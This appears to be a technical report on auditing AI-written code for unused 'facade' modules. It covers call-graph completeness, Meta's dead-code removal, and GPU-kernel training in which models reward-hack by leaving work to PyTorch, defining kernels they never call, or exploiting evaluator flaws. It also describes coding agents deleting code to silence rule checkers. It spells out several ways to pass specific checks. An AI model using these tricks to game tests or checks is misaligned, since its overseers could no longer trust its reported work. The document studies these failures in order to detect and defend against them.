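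The rule would work poorly in facade audits, because some of its signs also occur in facades. If an agent delivers a tax calculator as a class that nothing uses, the search reaches none of its methods and the verdict becomes "unknown". An agent could get the same result by naming its function `_tax_due`. Someone would have to check the unknown cases, or the facades among them would pass the audit.

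### How complete other call graphs are

Researchers usually measure a static graph's completeness by recall, the share of calls or functions seen in real runs that the graph also contains. Recall varies too much between languages, programs and tools for an audit to rely on a single figure.

Java has some of the best results. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) measured a median recall of 88% on 31 real programs. Support for dynamic features, such as loading a class by name, raised the median to 94% but made the analysis much slower. The main gaps came from objects created by non-Java code and from methods that the Java runtime calls without an explicit call in the program. Python's `with` blocks also call methods implicitly, which causes the same difficulty.

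A median can hide complete failures. *Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) compared eight ways of building call graphs for four Java programs. On one small program, seven of the eight found every method that ran. On Xerces, an XML parser, four found at least 99% of the methods in the program's core and the other four found none. The whole difference came from one step, in which Java creates an object from a class name stored in a setting.

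Static analysis tools do much worse on Android apps. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 tools on 126 apps and found that on average they missed 61% of the methods that ran. The runs were only five minutes of random taps and inputs, so the true share may be higher. Android itself calls many of an app's methods, for example when a background task finishes. If a tool misses one of these calls, it can also miss hundreds of methods that run as a result.

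*DyPyBench* (2024) ran the tests of 39 Python projects and compared the observed calls with call graphs built by the tool PyCG. PyCG's graphs contained 49% of the calls and 48.5% of the functions called. But 59% of the missing functions were part of Python itself, such as the method that strips spaces from text, which a facade audit doesn't need. Leaving them out raises the share of functions found to about 70%. According to Helm and colleagues, PyCG's recall against hand-drawn graphs was also about 70%.

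Filling the gaps in a call graph can also add false calls, as research on JavaScript suggests. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) tested ten versions of a to-do list application. A method that mostly ignored functions passed between other functions found 37% of the calls, while a more inclusive method found 76%. On the version written with React, however, fewer than 5% of the calls reported by the more inclusive method occurred in the actual runs. Some of the others may be possible in runs nobody tried, but many are probably wrong, and a wrong one can make a facade look connected.

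Samhi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Android, where the analysis methods that reported fewer doubtful calls also missed more real ones. The 2020 Java study found little connection between doubtful calls and missed ones. The trade-off may therefore depend on how particular tools work, and an auditor would do best to test the chosen tool on a program like the one under review.

### Attempts to repair the graph

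Since 2025, researchers have tried training models to fill in the arrows missing from call graphs. In *Call Me Maybe*, Bhuiyan, Pellegrino and colleagues (2025) started from CodeQL, which could not resolve 60% of the calls in their experiments with JavaScript libraries. Their model represents the whole program as a network of connected pieces and ranks every function in the project as a possible target of a call.

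The model ranked the right function first in 42% of cases and in its top five in 72%. The paper's abstract describes the 42% as success on calls that CodeQL could not resolve, but that figure comes from calls that CodeQL had resolved and the researchers had held back. The researchers also tested the model on calls that CodeQL had missed in ten libraries. In those tests, the right function was in the top five almost 72% of the time on average, though the model struggled to rank it first in one library.

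A ranked list can help a person judge whether anything could call a module, but adding the guesses to the graph automatically would be risky. If a call has one real target, at least four of the top five guesses are wrong, and any of them could lead to a facade. *iResolveX* (2026), which works on compiled programs, also combines a learned model with conventional analysis and argues that neither is enough alone.

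Older language models did poorly when asked to find unused code on their own. Venkatesh, Sunil and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models*, found that 24 models, including GPT-4o, built worse call graphs for Python and JavaScript than conventional tools did. *DCE-LLM* (2025) reported that general-purpose models found fewer than half of the pieces of unused code in its tests. Deciding that nothing uses a function requires keeping track of the whole program, and those models did this poorly. Current models are far stronger, so these results are little guide to how well a new one would do.

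In November 2026, Rafieian and colleagues had agents look for the cause of each gap. Their system compares a Java program's static graph with its real runs, picks a call that the graph lacks, and has an agent study the code of both the program and the tool. The agent has to explain which pattern the tool failed to handle and where in the tool the failure occurs. The system accepts the explanation only if three things support it:

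1. Added monitoring code detects the pattern while the program runs.
2. A small test program reproduces the missing arrow.
3. A warning at the suspected place in the tool appears when the tool meets the pattern.

The warnings then stay in the tool. On programs the agents had not studied, they flagged 74% to 92% of the gaps without anyone running those programs. They could give the "unknown" verdict a better basis, because each warning appears at the call the tool can't follow rather than at a function far below it. An auditor who saw one near the entry point would know to check that call before concluding that a module is dead. The paper did not test this use.

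Programmers can also change the program to suit the tool. Rafieian and colleagues gave their reports to a coding agent, which removed 30 of 47 problem patterns while keeping the programs working. A team that plans to audit its agents' code could ask for plain calls from the start, though this would sacrifice some flexibility.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an audit with modest error rates can produce mostly false alarms if facades are rare. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 modules, 5% are facades. The company's audit detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the sound modules.

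There are 50 facades, and the audit flags an average of 47.5 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound modules. The precision is

47.5 / (47.5 + 95) = 1/3.

Two out of three alarms flag a sound module. If 40% of the modules were facades, close to the share of cells the audit flagged in the table experiment, the same audit's precision would be 86%. An audit is therefore more convincing when agents often build facades, such as on tasks where they can see the tests.

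The assumed rate of 10% could be too low for Python. In Sublist3r, 70 functions ran, and Joern's graph showed 19 of them (27%) as unreachable. That rate would lower the precision in the example to about 16%. In asciinema the share was 91%, which would make the audit useless. An audit of modules might err less often than these rates for functions, because one reachable function is enough to show that a module is connected.

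Running the program can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose that realistic runs use 80% of the wrongly flagged modules, and that none of the flagged facades ever runs:

| | Facades | Sound modules | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All modules | 50 | 950 | – |
| Flagged in the call graph | 47.5 | 95 | 33% |
| Flagged, and did not run | 47.5 | 19 | 71% |

The reviewers have about 67 modules to examine instead of 143. The reduction would be smaller if people rarely used the modules that call graphs miss, as may be true of optional plug-ins.

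The runs have to start where a user would, because unit tests can execute code that the program itself never reaches, as Helm and colleagues warn. When Python loads a file, it executes the line that begins each function definition but not the body. So if the checkout page imports `tax.py` but never calls it, a simple coverage report will still show some lines of `tax.py` as executed. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski avoided this by counting only statements inside a function's body. A module that runs but whose result is never used would still pass.

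A function that did not run may still be needed. Some of asciinema's notification code ran only when someone pressed the pause key during a recording. The researchers ran Sublist3r without a network connection, so its code for handling successful search results could not run. With asciinema's integration script alone, they would have found no evidence that 27 live functions were in use. The modules left after the second check are candidates for review, and a person still has to consider what input or setting might reach them.

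Recording every call is also slow. In *DyPyBench*, running a project's tests took an average of 71 seconds, but recording the call graph at the same time took 215 minutes. Static analysis can be slow too, although simpler repository checks run quickly. PyCG failed on 11 of the 50 projects, six of them because it had not finished after six hours. An auditor double-checking a list of suspect functions can record much less, because they need to know only which functions ran.

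### Deleting dead code at Meta

Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, a system that combines call graphs with usage records on a far larger scale. It searches hundreds of millions of lines for unused code and proposes deleting it.

SCARF starts with a dependency graph from the company's compilers and adds information from operating logs, such as which web addresses receive requests. The logs help with code like a table that connects the address `/photos/` to the function that displays photos. The program can always look up that function, so the graph alone can't show that it is dead. If the logs show that nobody requests `/photos/`, SCARF can remove the entry and then the code that only this entry used.

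Earlier versions examined one piece of code at a time and looked for pieces that nothing referred to. They missed groups of dead functions that refer to each other, such as `tax_due` and `rate_for` if each called the other. Searching the whole graph increased the amount of dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%.

As a last precaution, SCARF searches the text of the code for the name of anything it plans to delete. The search can find calls by name, which a graph can miss. It also causes SCARF to keep some dead code, but Meta considers a wrong deletion the more serious error. The reference count in the table experiment was also biased towards "in use". In a facade audit, an agent could exploit such a search by mentioning an unused module's name in a comment, so that the module appears to be in use.

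SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code in over 370,000 change requests over five years. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) also gives five years, but the abstract of the conference paper, *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), attributes 104 million lines to "the last year alone". Five years is probably right, since both of Meta's more detailed accounts use it.

Engineers review most of the deletions SCARF proposes and use the mistakes they find to improve its analysis. For some languages, Meta trusts SCARF enough to let it delete code without review. Some wrong deletions have still reached the live service, usually because the code was used in a way SCARF did not detect. Meta doesn't publish an error rate.

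A facade audit can also combine the call graph with usage logs, but not when the software is delivered, because a module that an agent has just finished has no logs yet. Even after delivery, a working module for yearly tax returns might go months without any.

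## GPU kernels that were written but not used

A GPU kernel is a small program for a graphics processor, and AI systems need fast ones. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to write kernels. Each answer usually fits in a single file, so an audit can trace its calls far more easily than it can trace asciinema's. But the developers made the audit part of the training score, so training makes all high-scoring code more common, including code that passes the audit without doing what the audit is meant to check for.

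### Why calling PyTorch pays

Most of these groups use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task gives a reference program written with PyTorch, a library of ready-made operations for machine learning. The model must replace those operations with its own kernels that produce the same output, ideally faster. Level 1 tasks contain one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 tasks chain several operations that one kernel could combine, and Level 3 tasks are whole neural networks. An evaluator runs both programs on random inputs, compares their outputs and times them.

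Here is a simplified task with an empty answer. The answer uses Triton, a Python-like language in which the marker `@triton.jit` turns a function into a kernel.

```
# Reference
class Model:
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(torch.matmul(x, self.weight))

# Answer
@triton.jit
def fused_kernel(x, weight, output):
    ...

class ModelNew:
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(torch.matmul(x, self.weight))
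```

As with the tax shop's checkout page, the output is right, so correctness tests can't detect that `fused_kernel` is dead code. Timing isn't conclusive either, because this answer runs about as fast as the reference, and so do many answers that use their kernels.

An answer like this can also earn a good score in training. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained the model QwQ-32B to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for its graphics processors. A program with wrong output scored zero. A correct one scored

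0.3 + (reference time / program time).

A copy of the reference therefore scores 1.3, while a working kernel that runs at half the reference's speed scores 0.8, so a model that can't yet write fast kernels scores higher by copying.

The training method makes this worse. It compares 16 attempts at the same task and expresses each score in standard deviations from the group's average. If 15 attempts fail and one copies the reference, the copy scores √15, or almost four, standard deviations above the average. That figure would be the same if the copy received a reward of only 0.01, so a smaller reward would not discourage copying. The reward has to be zero, which requires an automated check to recognise copies, because the final training run alone generated about 20,000 programs, too many for people to check by hand.

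### Banned words and a required marker

In early experiments with a smaller model, Baronio and colleagues often saw three kinds of reward hacking. The model copied the PyTorch code, wrapped a broken kernel in a `try` statement that fell back on PyTorch, or inherited the reference's method through an otherwise empty class. In July 2025 they described a simple defense, which gave zero to any program containing `try`, `except`, `pass`, `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`. PyTorch keeps many of its ready-made operations in the last two.

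The researchers also switched to the stronger QwQ-32B, but it hacked some tasks too. On Level 2, it wrote kernels for simple steps and left the most compute-heavy step, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. In response, the researchers banned all of PyTorch's functional operators.

KernelBench's evaluator ran the reference implementation first, so the new kernel could receive memory that still held the reference's output. A kernel that calculated only part of the result would then pass. A structural audit would not have caught this flaw, because the kernel was real and properly called. The fix was to change the test to run the new kernel first.

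AutoTriton, another model from July 2025, had the opposite kind of rule. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoTriton's developers gave a score of zero to any program that lacked the marker `@triton.jit`. The model still produced programs like the one above, with a marked kernel that nothing called. The marker shows only that a kernel exists, much as the file `tax.py` showed only that the shop had a tax module.

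### Makora's six classes of hack

A reachability check requires more than a marker. In February 2026, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, described a check of this kind at Makora, a company that sells automated kernel writing. It has three steps:

1. Parse the program and list its kernels, which are the functions marked `@triton.jit` and any CUDA functions that the program loads.
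2. Start from the entry class and collect every name it mentions. If a name belongs to a function or class in the file, collect the names in its body too, and continue until nothing new appears.
3. Accept the program if at least one kernel's name is in the collection. Otherwise the reward is zero.

The Makora team had identified six classes of hack. Judging by the description of the check, reachability alone can catch only two of them, and those only some of the time:

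| Class | What the program does | Reachability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Leaves the work to PyTorch | Catches it if no kernel is reachable |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | Catches it if no other kernel is reachable |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel on a branch that never runs | Misses it |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores the result | Misses it |
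| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a kernel | Misses it |
| No-op kernel | Runs kernels that change nothing, for instance by adding zero | Misses it |

Whether the check catches the first two depends on what else is in the file, because it requires only one reachable kernel. A program could connect a trivial kernel, leave the important one unused, and still pass. The check also collects names rather than calls, so a kernel that the program mentions but never launches would count as reachable. Ghost optimization corresponds to the tax shop's setting that is always off, and unused output corresponds to the discarded tax figure.

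Makora's second defense uses GPT-5 as a judge. The judge reads each program that passes the reachability check, and its prompt lists the known hacks and includes a label for unfamiliar ones. It can in principle catch all six classes, but it may miss the same things as the model being trained, which was also GPT-5.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 problems raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0% on an extended KernelBench of 264 problems, with one attempt per problem. The share that beat TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. The correct kernels still averaged only 0.81 times the speed of the compiler's code, up from 0.73. Makora's full agent, which uses the tuned model in a longer search, solved up to 97.4% of the problems and beat the compiler on 72.9%.

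Tehrani and colleagues don't report how often any of the six hacks occurred, before or after training. They also didn't train a model without the checks or measure how often the judge was wrong. If hacks counted as failures in the evaluation, as they did in training, part of the 33-point gain may come from GPT-5 learning to stop using them. The reward gave the model a reason to use hacks, because a correct program that matched the compiler's speed earned about 0.55 out of 1, while an honest kernel at half that speed earned 0.43.

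### The Ascend checker's four grounds for rejection

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, published a stricter static check in October 2026. They work at Huawei and trained Qwen3.6-35B to write Triton kernels for the company's Ascend processors. Their checker parses each program without running it and rejects it on any of four grounds:

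1. The program has no kernel, or its kernels have empty bodies.
2. The entry function, `forward`, never invokes a kernel that the program defines. The checker follows calls through helper functions in the same file.
3. PyTorch still does part of the calculation. Apart from launching kernels, `forward` may only use a short list of PyTorch functions that allocate memory or rearrange data.
4. All the kernels that run are placeholders, which load data and store it unchanged.

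The third ground is the most powerful because it covers most of what reachability misses. In a ghost optimization, the branch that runs calls PyTorch, and the checker finds that call because it reads every branch. An identity kernel copies a result that PyTorch computed. If a program doesn't use its kernel's output, something else must have produced the right answer. Once the checker has excluded every other source, a correct output is good evidence that the kernel computed it.

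The fourth ground would miss a kernel that adds zero to its input, because the checker does not count this as storing the input unchanged and so would not classify the kernel as a placeholder. The third ground would still reject the program if PyTorch did the actual computation.

The checker also blocks indirect ways around these rules, such as looking up a PyTorch function by name at runtime, or computing values outside the kernel and passing them in as a table. Static call graphs tend to miss functions looked up by name, but the checker can forbid such lookups, which an auditor of an ordinary repository can rarely do.

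A kernel that calculates nothing could still pass if a task's correct output is always the same, because it can write that constant without involving any other code. Tehrani and colleagues found such tasks in the original KernelBench and removed them from their version.

Passing the static check earns only 0.02 of a possible 1.30 points, but a program that fails it also gets no points for correctness or speed, because the evaluator stops at the first failed stage. The agent's instructions include the rules, and each rejection comes with a suggested repair. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the checker rejected programs or how often it was wrong.

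### How often hacks occurred

The best figures on hacks come from two other papers. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without a verifier that combines a set of rules with a model judge, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. The rules look for calls to Triton kernels and flag the use of PyTorch's modules. They also trained their own models with the verifier in the reward, starting from Qwen3-8B, which they first trained on examples written by either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B, both larger models.

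The figures are percentages of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts was correct:

| Model | Level 1, no verifier | Level 1, verifier | Level 2, no verifier | Level 2, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| KernelLLM | 34 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 examples only | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| The same, then trained with the verifier | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
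| GPT-OSS examples only | 73 | 64 | 25 | 13 |
| The same, then trained with the verifier | 78 | 76 | 30 | 23 |

On Level 1, the verifier lowered AutoTriton's result by 30 points but lowered the results of models trained with the verifier by only two or three. Woo and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that their model learned to write genuine code. The Level 2 results support this less well. For the model that started from DeepSeek-R1's examples, the verifier lowered the result by 54 points both before and after training with it. That training used only single-operation tasks like those in Level 1, so what the model learned about avoiding PyTorch may not have carried over to longer tasks.

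The prompt in these tests allowed models to replace some operations and "leave others unchanged", but the judge's instructions forbade leaving any core computation to PyTorch. A model that followed the prompt could therefore fail the verifier, especially on Level 2, where each task has several operations. For this reason, AutoTriton's Level 2 result does not mean that 93% of its answers were attempts to cheat. The conflict probably explains much of Claude 3.7's drop from 65% to 14%.

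Training data may be another cause. KernelLLM was trained only on examples, so it had no reward to exploit. Woo and colleagues found that its dataset, KernelBook, includes programs in which PyTorch does a convolution and the Triton kernel only adds a constant to each channel. A model that imitates such programs will also leave work to PyTorch.

Liu and colleagues recorded which kernels ran and counted a program as a hack if it launched no Triton kernel. About 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 programs were hacks by this measure, compared with 1.7% for their own 14-billion-parameter model. The share of hacks on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3% during that model's training.

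The estimate for AutoTriton therefore depends heavily on the check. Woo and colleagues' verifier rejected 35% of its single attempts on Level 1, over three times as many as the run-time check did. The difference is larger on Level 2, where Liu and colleagues found that 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs were correct, launched a kernel and were at least as fast as PyTorch. Woo and colleagues' verifier accepted a correct program for 1% of tasks on that level. The groups used different hardware and sampling, but the main reason for the difference is probably that a program with one small kernel passes the run-time check but fails the verifier.

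### Honest code that the checks reject

None of these papers gives a false-positive rate, but some of the rules would clearly reject sound code. `try` is Python's ordinary way of handling errors, and `pass` is its standard placeholder where the syntax requires a statement but there is nothing to do. If Baronio and colleagues' search covers comments, it would also reject a program whose comments mention a "forward pass", the usual term for running a network. One of their own reference programs has such a comment.

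The Kevin paper's description of the rule against `torch.nn` must leave out some exceptions. The kernel it presents as a highlight of Kevin's work begins with `class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module)` and stores its weights in a `torch.nn.Parameter`. Both uses are legitimate, and the prompt allowed some parts of `torch.nn`, but a check without exceptions would have given this kernel a score of zero.

Rules about what PyTorch may do are harder to set, because good engineers often leave an operation to a library. In one example from Liu and colleagues, their model combined most of a network's operations into Triton kernels but kept the library's convolution, which is very hard to beat. The model's kernels accounted for 86% of the program's GPU time. The Ascend checker would reject this program, and Woo and colleagues' judge should too if it follows its instructions. The judge also has to reject kernels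 that don't address a known bottleneck or make good use of the GPU, which are matters of quality rather than honesty.

Strict rules may also produce slower programs. After training, Zhou and colleagues' model solved 35 of the 100 Level 2 tasks, but only seven of its programs were at least as fast as PyTorch. No one has tested how much of this slowness comes from the ban on library operations.

False positives matter less in training than in an audit. If a rule denies a model its reward for using `try`, the model can learn to write kernels without it, with little harm. In an audit of an existing repository, the same rule would flag nearly every file that handles errors.

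### Recording what runs

For their check, Liu and colleagues modify the part of Triton that launches kernels so that it records each launch. They run every program in both of PyTorch's modes, one for training a network and one for using it, because one program had looked very fast by skipping the real computation in training mode, which is the default.

A record of kernel launches reveals ghost optimizations and forgotten kernels, at least when no other kernel runs. It doesn't reveal when the program ignores a kernel's output, or when a kernel only copies data or adds zero. No-op ablation, which replaces a kernel with one that does nothing, would expose the ignored output but not the copying kernel, since the tests would fail without the copy.

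Liu and colleagues trained one model without the check and then evaluated all their models with it. The model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the model trained with it kept improving. But many of its gains were small. The share of programs at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The model often wrote a kernel for a trivial part of the program and left the rest to PyTorch. In one program, its kernel took 0.014% of the processor time.

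To discourage this, the researchers added the kernels' share of the running time to the reward. A correct program then earned

1 + speedup + (time in its own kernels / total time).

A program could increase this share with useless work, but its speedup would fall by the same amount. Suppose PyTorch needs time *T* for the whole task, and the program adds a pointless kernel that takes time *t*. Its speedup is *T*/(*T* + *t*) and its kernel's share is *t*/(*T* + *t*). These always add up to 1, so the reward is the same as with no kernel at all. A complete kernel at half the reference's speed earns more, 0.5 + 1 on these two terms. The researchers also discarded training samples in which the share was below 0.3. A useless kernel could pass this filter by running long enough, because the filter ignores speed.

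With both changes, noticeably more programs reached the 1.2 threshold. Run-time evidence therefore shows how much of the work the kernel does, which a static check can't show.

Checking programs by running them on a graphics processor takes longer than checking their code statically. Makora's cache of earlier results answered about 16% of requests and saved 228 hours of evaluation in three weeks. At that rate, running everything would have taken about 1,400 hours. The Ascend evaluator saves some of this time by doing its static check first, so programs without a real kernel are never run.

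### Testing inside a real framework

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) tests kernels inside the software that would use them. Its 31 tasks are based on changes that developers of frameworks such as PyTorch and vLLM had accepted. In each task, an AI model writes a kernel that replaces the original in the framework. The researchers then run unit tests, check whether AI models running on the framework are still as accurate, and measure the speed of the whole system. The tested models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, completed an average of 18.7% of the tasks. Accuracy was maintained in 47.7% of cases, and the average speed barely changed.

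Huang and colleagues argue that such tests are hard to game because a faster system is what the developer wants. This is convincing for large improvements, but if a genuine kernel typically leaves the speed unchanged, an unused kernel would produce much the same test result.

Another advantage of the benchmark is that the framework already contains the code that launches the kernel. The model fills in a function with a fixed name and inputs, so it has less opportunity to leave its kernel unconnected. For the same reason, a developer who wants a reusable library could write the application that uses it instead of having the agent write it.

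### Training on the check or keeping it back

AutoTriton is the closest thing to a test of what happens when developers train a model on a weak structural check and others audit the result. Its reward required programs to contain a marker. Two groups later examined its programs with checks not used in its training, and both found many that contained the marker but made no real use of a kernel.

AutoTriton's training may even have made this worse. Before training, its base model produced at least one program that Woo and colleagues' verifier accepted for 49% of Level 2 tasks, compared with 11% afterwards. When Woo and colleagues trained the same base model with their verifier in the reward, the figure rose from 49% to 86%. The two training methods differed in other ways, including their data, but the results fit the idea that a model learns to produce whatever its reward check accepts.

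Developers probably shouldn't leave structural checks out of training altogether, because Liu and colleagues' model soon stopped improving without them. But a low hack rate is hard to interpret when a model was trained with the same check that measures it, as both Liu and colleagues' and Woo and colleagues' models were. The 1.7% rate for Liu and colleagues' model shows that it learned to launch kernels, but not how many of those kernels were useless. Comparing that rate with AutoTriton's 10% is also not quite fair, because AutoTriton never trained against that check.

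Telling a model the rules may achieve much of what training does. In a separate comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3.6-35B their checker, its repair suggestions and a collection of Ascend documentation. It then solved 71 Level 1 tasks, up from 49, and 34 Level 2 tasks, up from 7. Their trained model solved 73 and 35 respectively. The researchers added all these aids at once, so the contribution of the structural check is unknown.

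It would be safer to train a model with one check and audit it with another that it has never trained against. None of these papers tried this, but Woo and colleagues' verifier could examine programs from Liu and colleagues' model, under a prompt that states the verifier's rules. People would then have to read a sample of the programs that both checks accepted, since only that would show how many empty kernels get past both.

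## Project rules that agents can satisfy by repair or by deletion

A model that writes kernels learns from a check during training, while a coding agent that receives a checker's findings as it works can revise its code until the findings disappear. Sometimes the quickest revision is to delete the code that broke the rule.

Suppose the tax shop keeps its data descriptions in a folder called `schemas` and its calculations in one called `services`, and a project rule forbids schemas from importing services. An agent adds a file that breaks the rule:

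```
# schemas/order.py
from services.tax import known_region

class Order:
    def validate(self):
        return known_region(self.region)
```

A good repair would move `known_region` to a shared file that both folders may import. The agent could also delete `validate` and the import, or delete `order.py`. All three changes satisfy the rule, but after either deletion the shop no longer checks whether it has a tax rate for the customer's region. The structure is then sound but the behavior is missing, unlike in a facade, so a behavioral test could catch the problem if someone has written one for the new feature.

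### Repairing planted violations

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, November 2026) measured how often agents repair such violations and how often they delete the code instead. The study used 30 pull requests (proposed code changes), each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects in five languages. Wynter planted 31 violations in 25 of the pull requests and left the other five sound. Some broke architecture rules, for example by having a data module import a web route. Others broke conventions, such as a ban on console output in service code. A few could be detected from the code alone, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name.

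The agent was Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1. It worked in three ways:

- Alone, it reviewed the pull request and fixed any problems it found.
- With findings, it had to fix what CodeAssure, a commercial checker, reported. Each finding gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, but no ready-made fix.
- With findings and a deletion check, it also received a report if a file that the pull request had added was gone.

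Each model worked on each pull request five times in each of these ways, for 1,350 runs in total. The table covers the 25 pull requests with violations, with 125 runs in each row. A repair had to compile and keep the new feature.

| Model | Help from the checker | Violation gone | Repaired | Added file removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 38% | 26% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Findings | 86% | 54% | 15% |
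| Haiku 4.5 | Findings and deletion check | 91% | 69% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | None | 72% | 46% | 25% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Findings | 97% | 70% | 23% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Findings and deletion check | 96% | 90% | 2% |
| Fable 5.1 | None | 80% | 45% | 35% |
| Fable 5.1 | Findings | 100% | 85% | 14% |
| Fable 5.1 | Findings and deletion check | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Fable, the largest model, removed files most often when it worked alone. Counting only whether the violation was gone would have given Fable 80% and ranked it above Sonnet, although the two repaired about the same share. When the models received findings without the deletion check, Sonnet removed files about as often as it had alone, and Haiku removed them slightly more often.

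The findings helped most when the models could not infer the rule from the code. Before the compile test, the three models working alone repaired violations visible in the code in 44 of 45 runs, but repaired architecture violations in only 37 of 135. With findings and the deletion check, they repaired architecture violations in 121 of 135.

This comparison mixes several changes, because the agents with findings also had narrower instructions and could make a second attempt. Only the deletion check differed between the second and third rows for each model, and it raised the repair rate by 15 points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. Fable's gain of 8 points could be due to chance.

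### Separating repair from removal

Wynter's team wrote a scoring program with a pattern for each planted violation. The program counted a run as repaired if every violation was gone and every non-test file the pull request had added still contained code. If any of those files had disappeared or held only comments, imports and the like, the program counted the run as a removal.

This rule would miss the deletion of `validate` from `order.py`, because the file still contains a class. The team therefore built the code from 851 apparent repairs, including some from a side comparison, and inspected the changes. Seventy-five failed. Fifty did not compile, partly because the agents had no compiler. In 21 Python repairs, the agent had kept the file but deleted a validator much like the one in the example. The other four were stubs, placeholders with no real content. The deletion check was switched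 on for eight of the 21 validator deletions but missed them because it looks only for missing or emptied files. Nobody ran the projects' tests, so some of the remaining repairs may behave wrongly.

Wynter discloses in the paper an affiliation with CodeAssure Labs, which develops the checker. The high removal rate without the deletion check and the low rate with it both make the product look useful. The scoring program is separate from the checker, but the same team wrote both. Other researchers can recompute the statistics from public data, but they need a confidentiality agreement to see and rescore the agents' changes. Independent replication would therefore be valuable, especially for the gains from the findings.

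The study gives little information about false positives. CodeAssure reported nothing on the five sound pull requests, but with only five cases, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. In 66 of 75 runs on these requests, agents without findings edited sound code or deleted the feature, perhaps because their instructions to fix problems implied that there were some.

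An incomplete report can also mislead an agent. One pull request broke four calls to a function, and the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, it had fixed all four calls in every run.

### Who writes the rules

Wynter also ran nine free analysis tools, in their default or standard settings, on the pull requests. Together the tools found 8 of the 31 violations. Six of the eight came up in the Rust build, mostly because the planted code did not compile or created circular dependencies between packages.

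The tools missed the rest because programming languages don't forbid a data module from importing a web route. That rule is specific to the project, and a tool can't enforce it until somebody writes it in a form the tool can read. CodeAssure found all 31 violations, seven of them only in part, but Wynter's team had configured it with each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that the violations broke. Several of the free tools also accept custom rules, so the comparison shows that knowing the rules is valuable but doesn't show that one analyser is better than another.

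Wynter's costs averaged $0.17 per pull request for Sonnet with findings and the deletion check. The costs cover only the models and the checker's usage, not licences or the work of writing rules. No study discussed here measured that work in hours, but it grows with the number of projects because a rule that names folders usually won't transfer from one project to another, though a ban on console output may.

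### From an instruction file to executable checks

Many projects already have rules in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, which agents read at the start of each session. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that turns these files into programs that check the agent's work. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" then applies only to backend tests. A language model rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense by itself.
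2. A model sorts the instructions into four groups, which concern commands, patterns in the code, dependencies between modules, and design principles that require judgment.
3. A coding agent writes a Python check for each instruction in the first three groups. For the last group, it writes guidance for a model that will judge the code.
4. The checks run while the agent works. They can block a command before it executes or give the location of a violation in the code.

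To limit false alarms, the agent that writes a check tries it on examples from the repository and revises it if it seems to flag sound code. The tool then tests whether the check runs. Developers can read, edit or disable each check before using it. The model's judgments about design principles produce only warnings.

ContextCov is designed to interpret unclear instructions strictly. If the instruction is "Use pnpm" (a program for installing JavaScript packages), ContextCov blocks three rival programs everywhere in the project, even if the developer had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm, while a missed violation stays in the code.

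The tool wrote 788 checks for 12 Python projects, and these reported 5,435 violations in the existing code. People examined a random sample of 384 of these reports and judged 82.8% to be correct. At that rate, more than 900 of the reports would be false alarms. The 82.8% figure doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed, or what share of the checks were faulty, because one bad check can produce many reports.

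Sharma then gave an agent running on GPT-5.2, since superseded, 300 bug-fixing tasks from the same projects. With feedback from the checks, 88.3% of its final changes had no violations, compared with 67.0% when it had only the instruction file and 50.3% when another model criticised its work. Sharma used the same checks for feedback and scoring, so the result mainly shows that the agent could satisfy them.

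The tests that came with the tasks are a more independent measure. The agent solved 172 tasks with the checks and 159 with only the instruction file. It had up to five rounds of correction with the checks and none with only the instruction file. The extra rounds alone probably don't explain the gain, because the agent had just as many with the critic and solved only 157 tasks. The checks took an average of 28 seconds per task to produce feedback, and the critic took 134 seconds.

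Automation makes rules easier to write, but people still have to review them. The 12 projects averaged 66 checks each. If a developer spent five minutes on each check, reviewing one project would take five and a half hours, and reviewing a hundred would take about 550 hours. Later reviews would be shorter because ContextCov rewrites only the checks whose instructions have changed.

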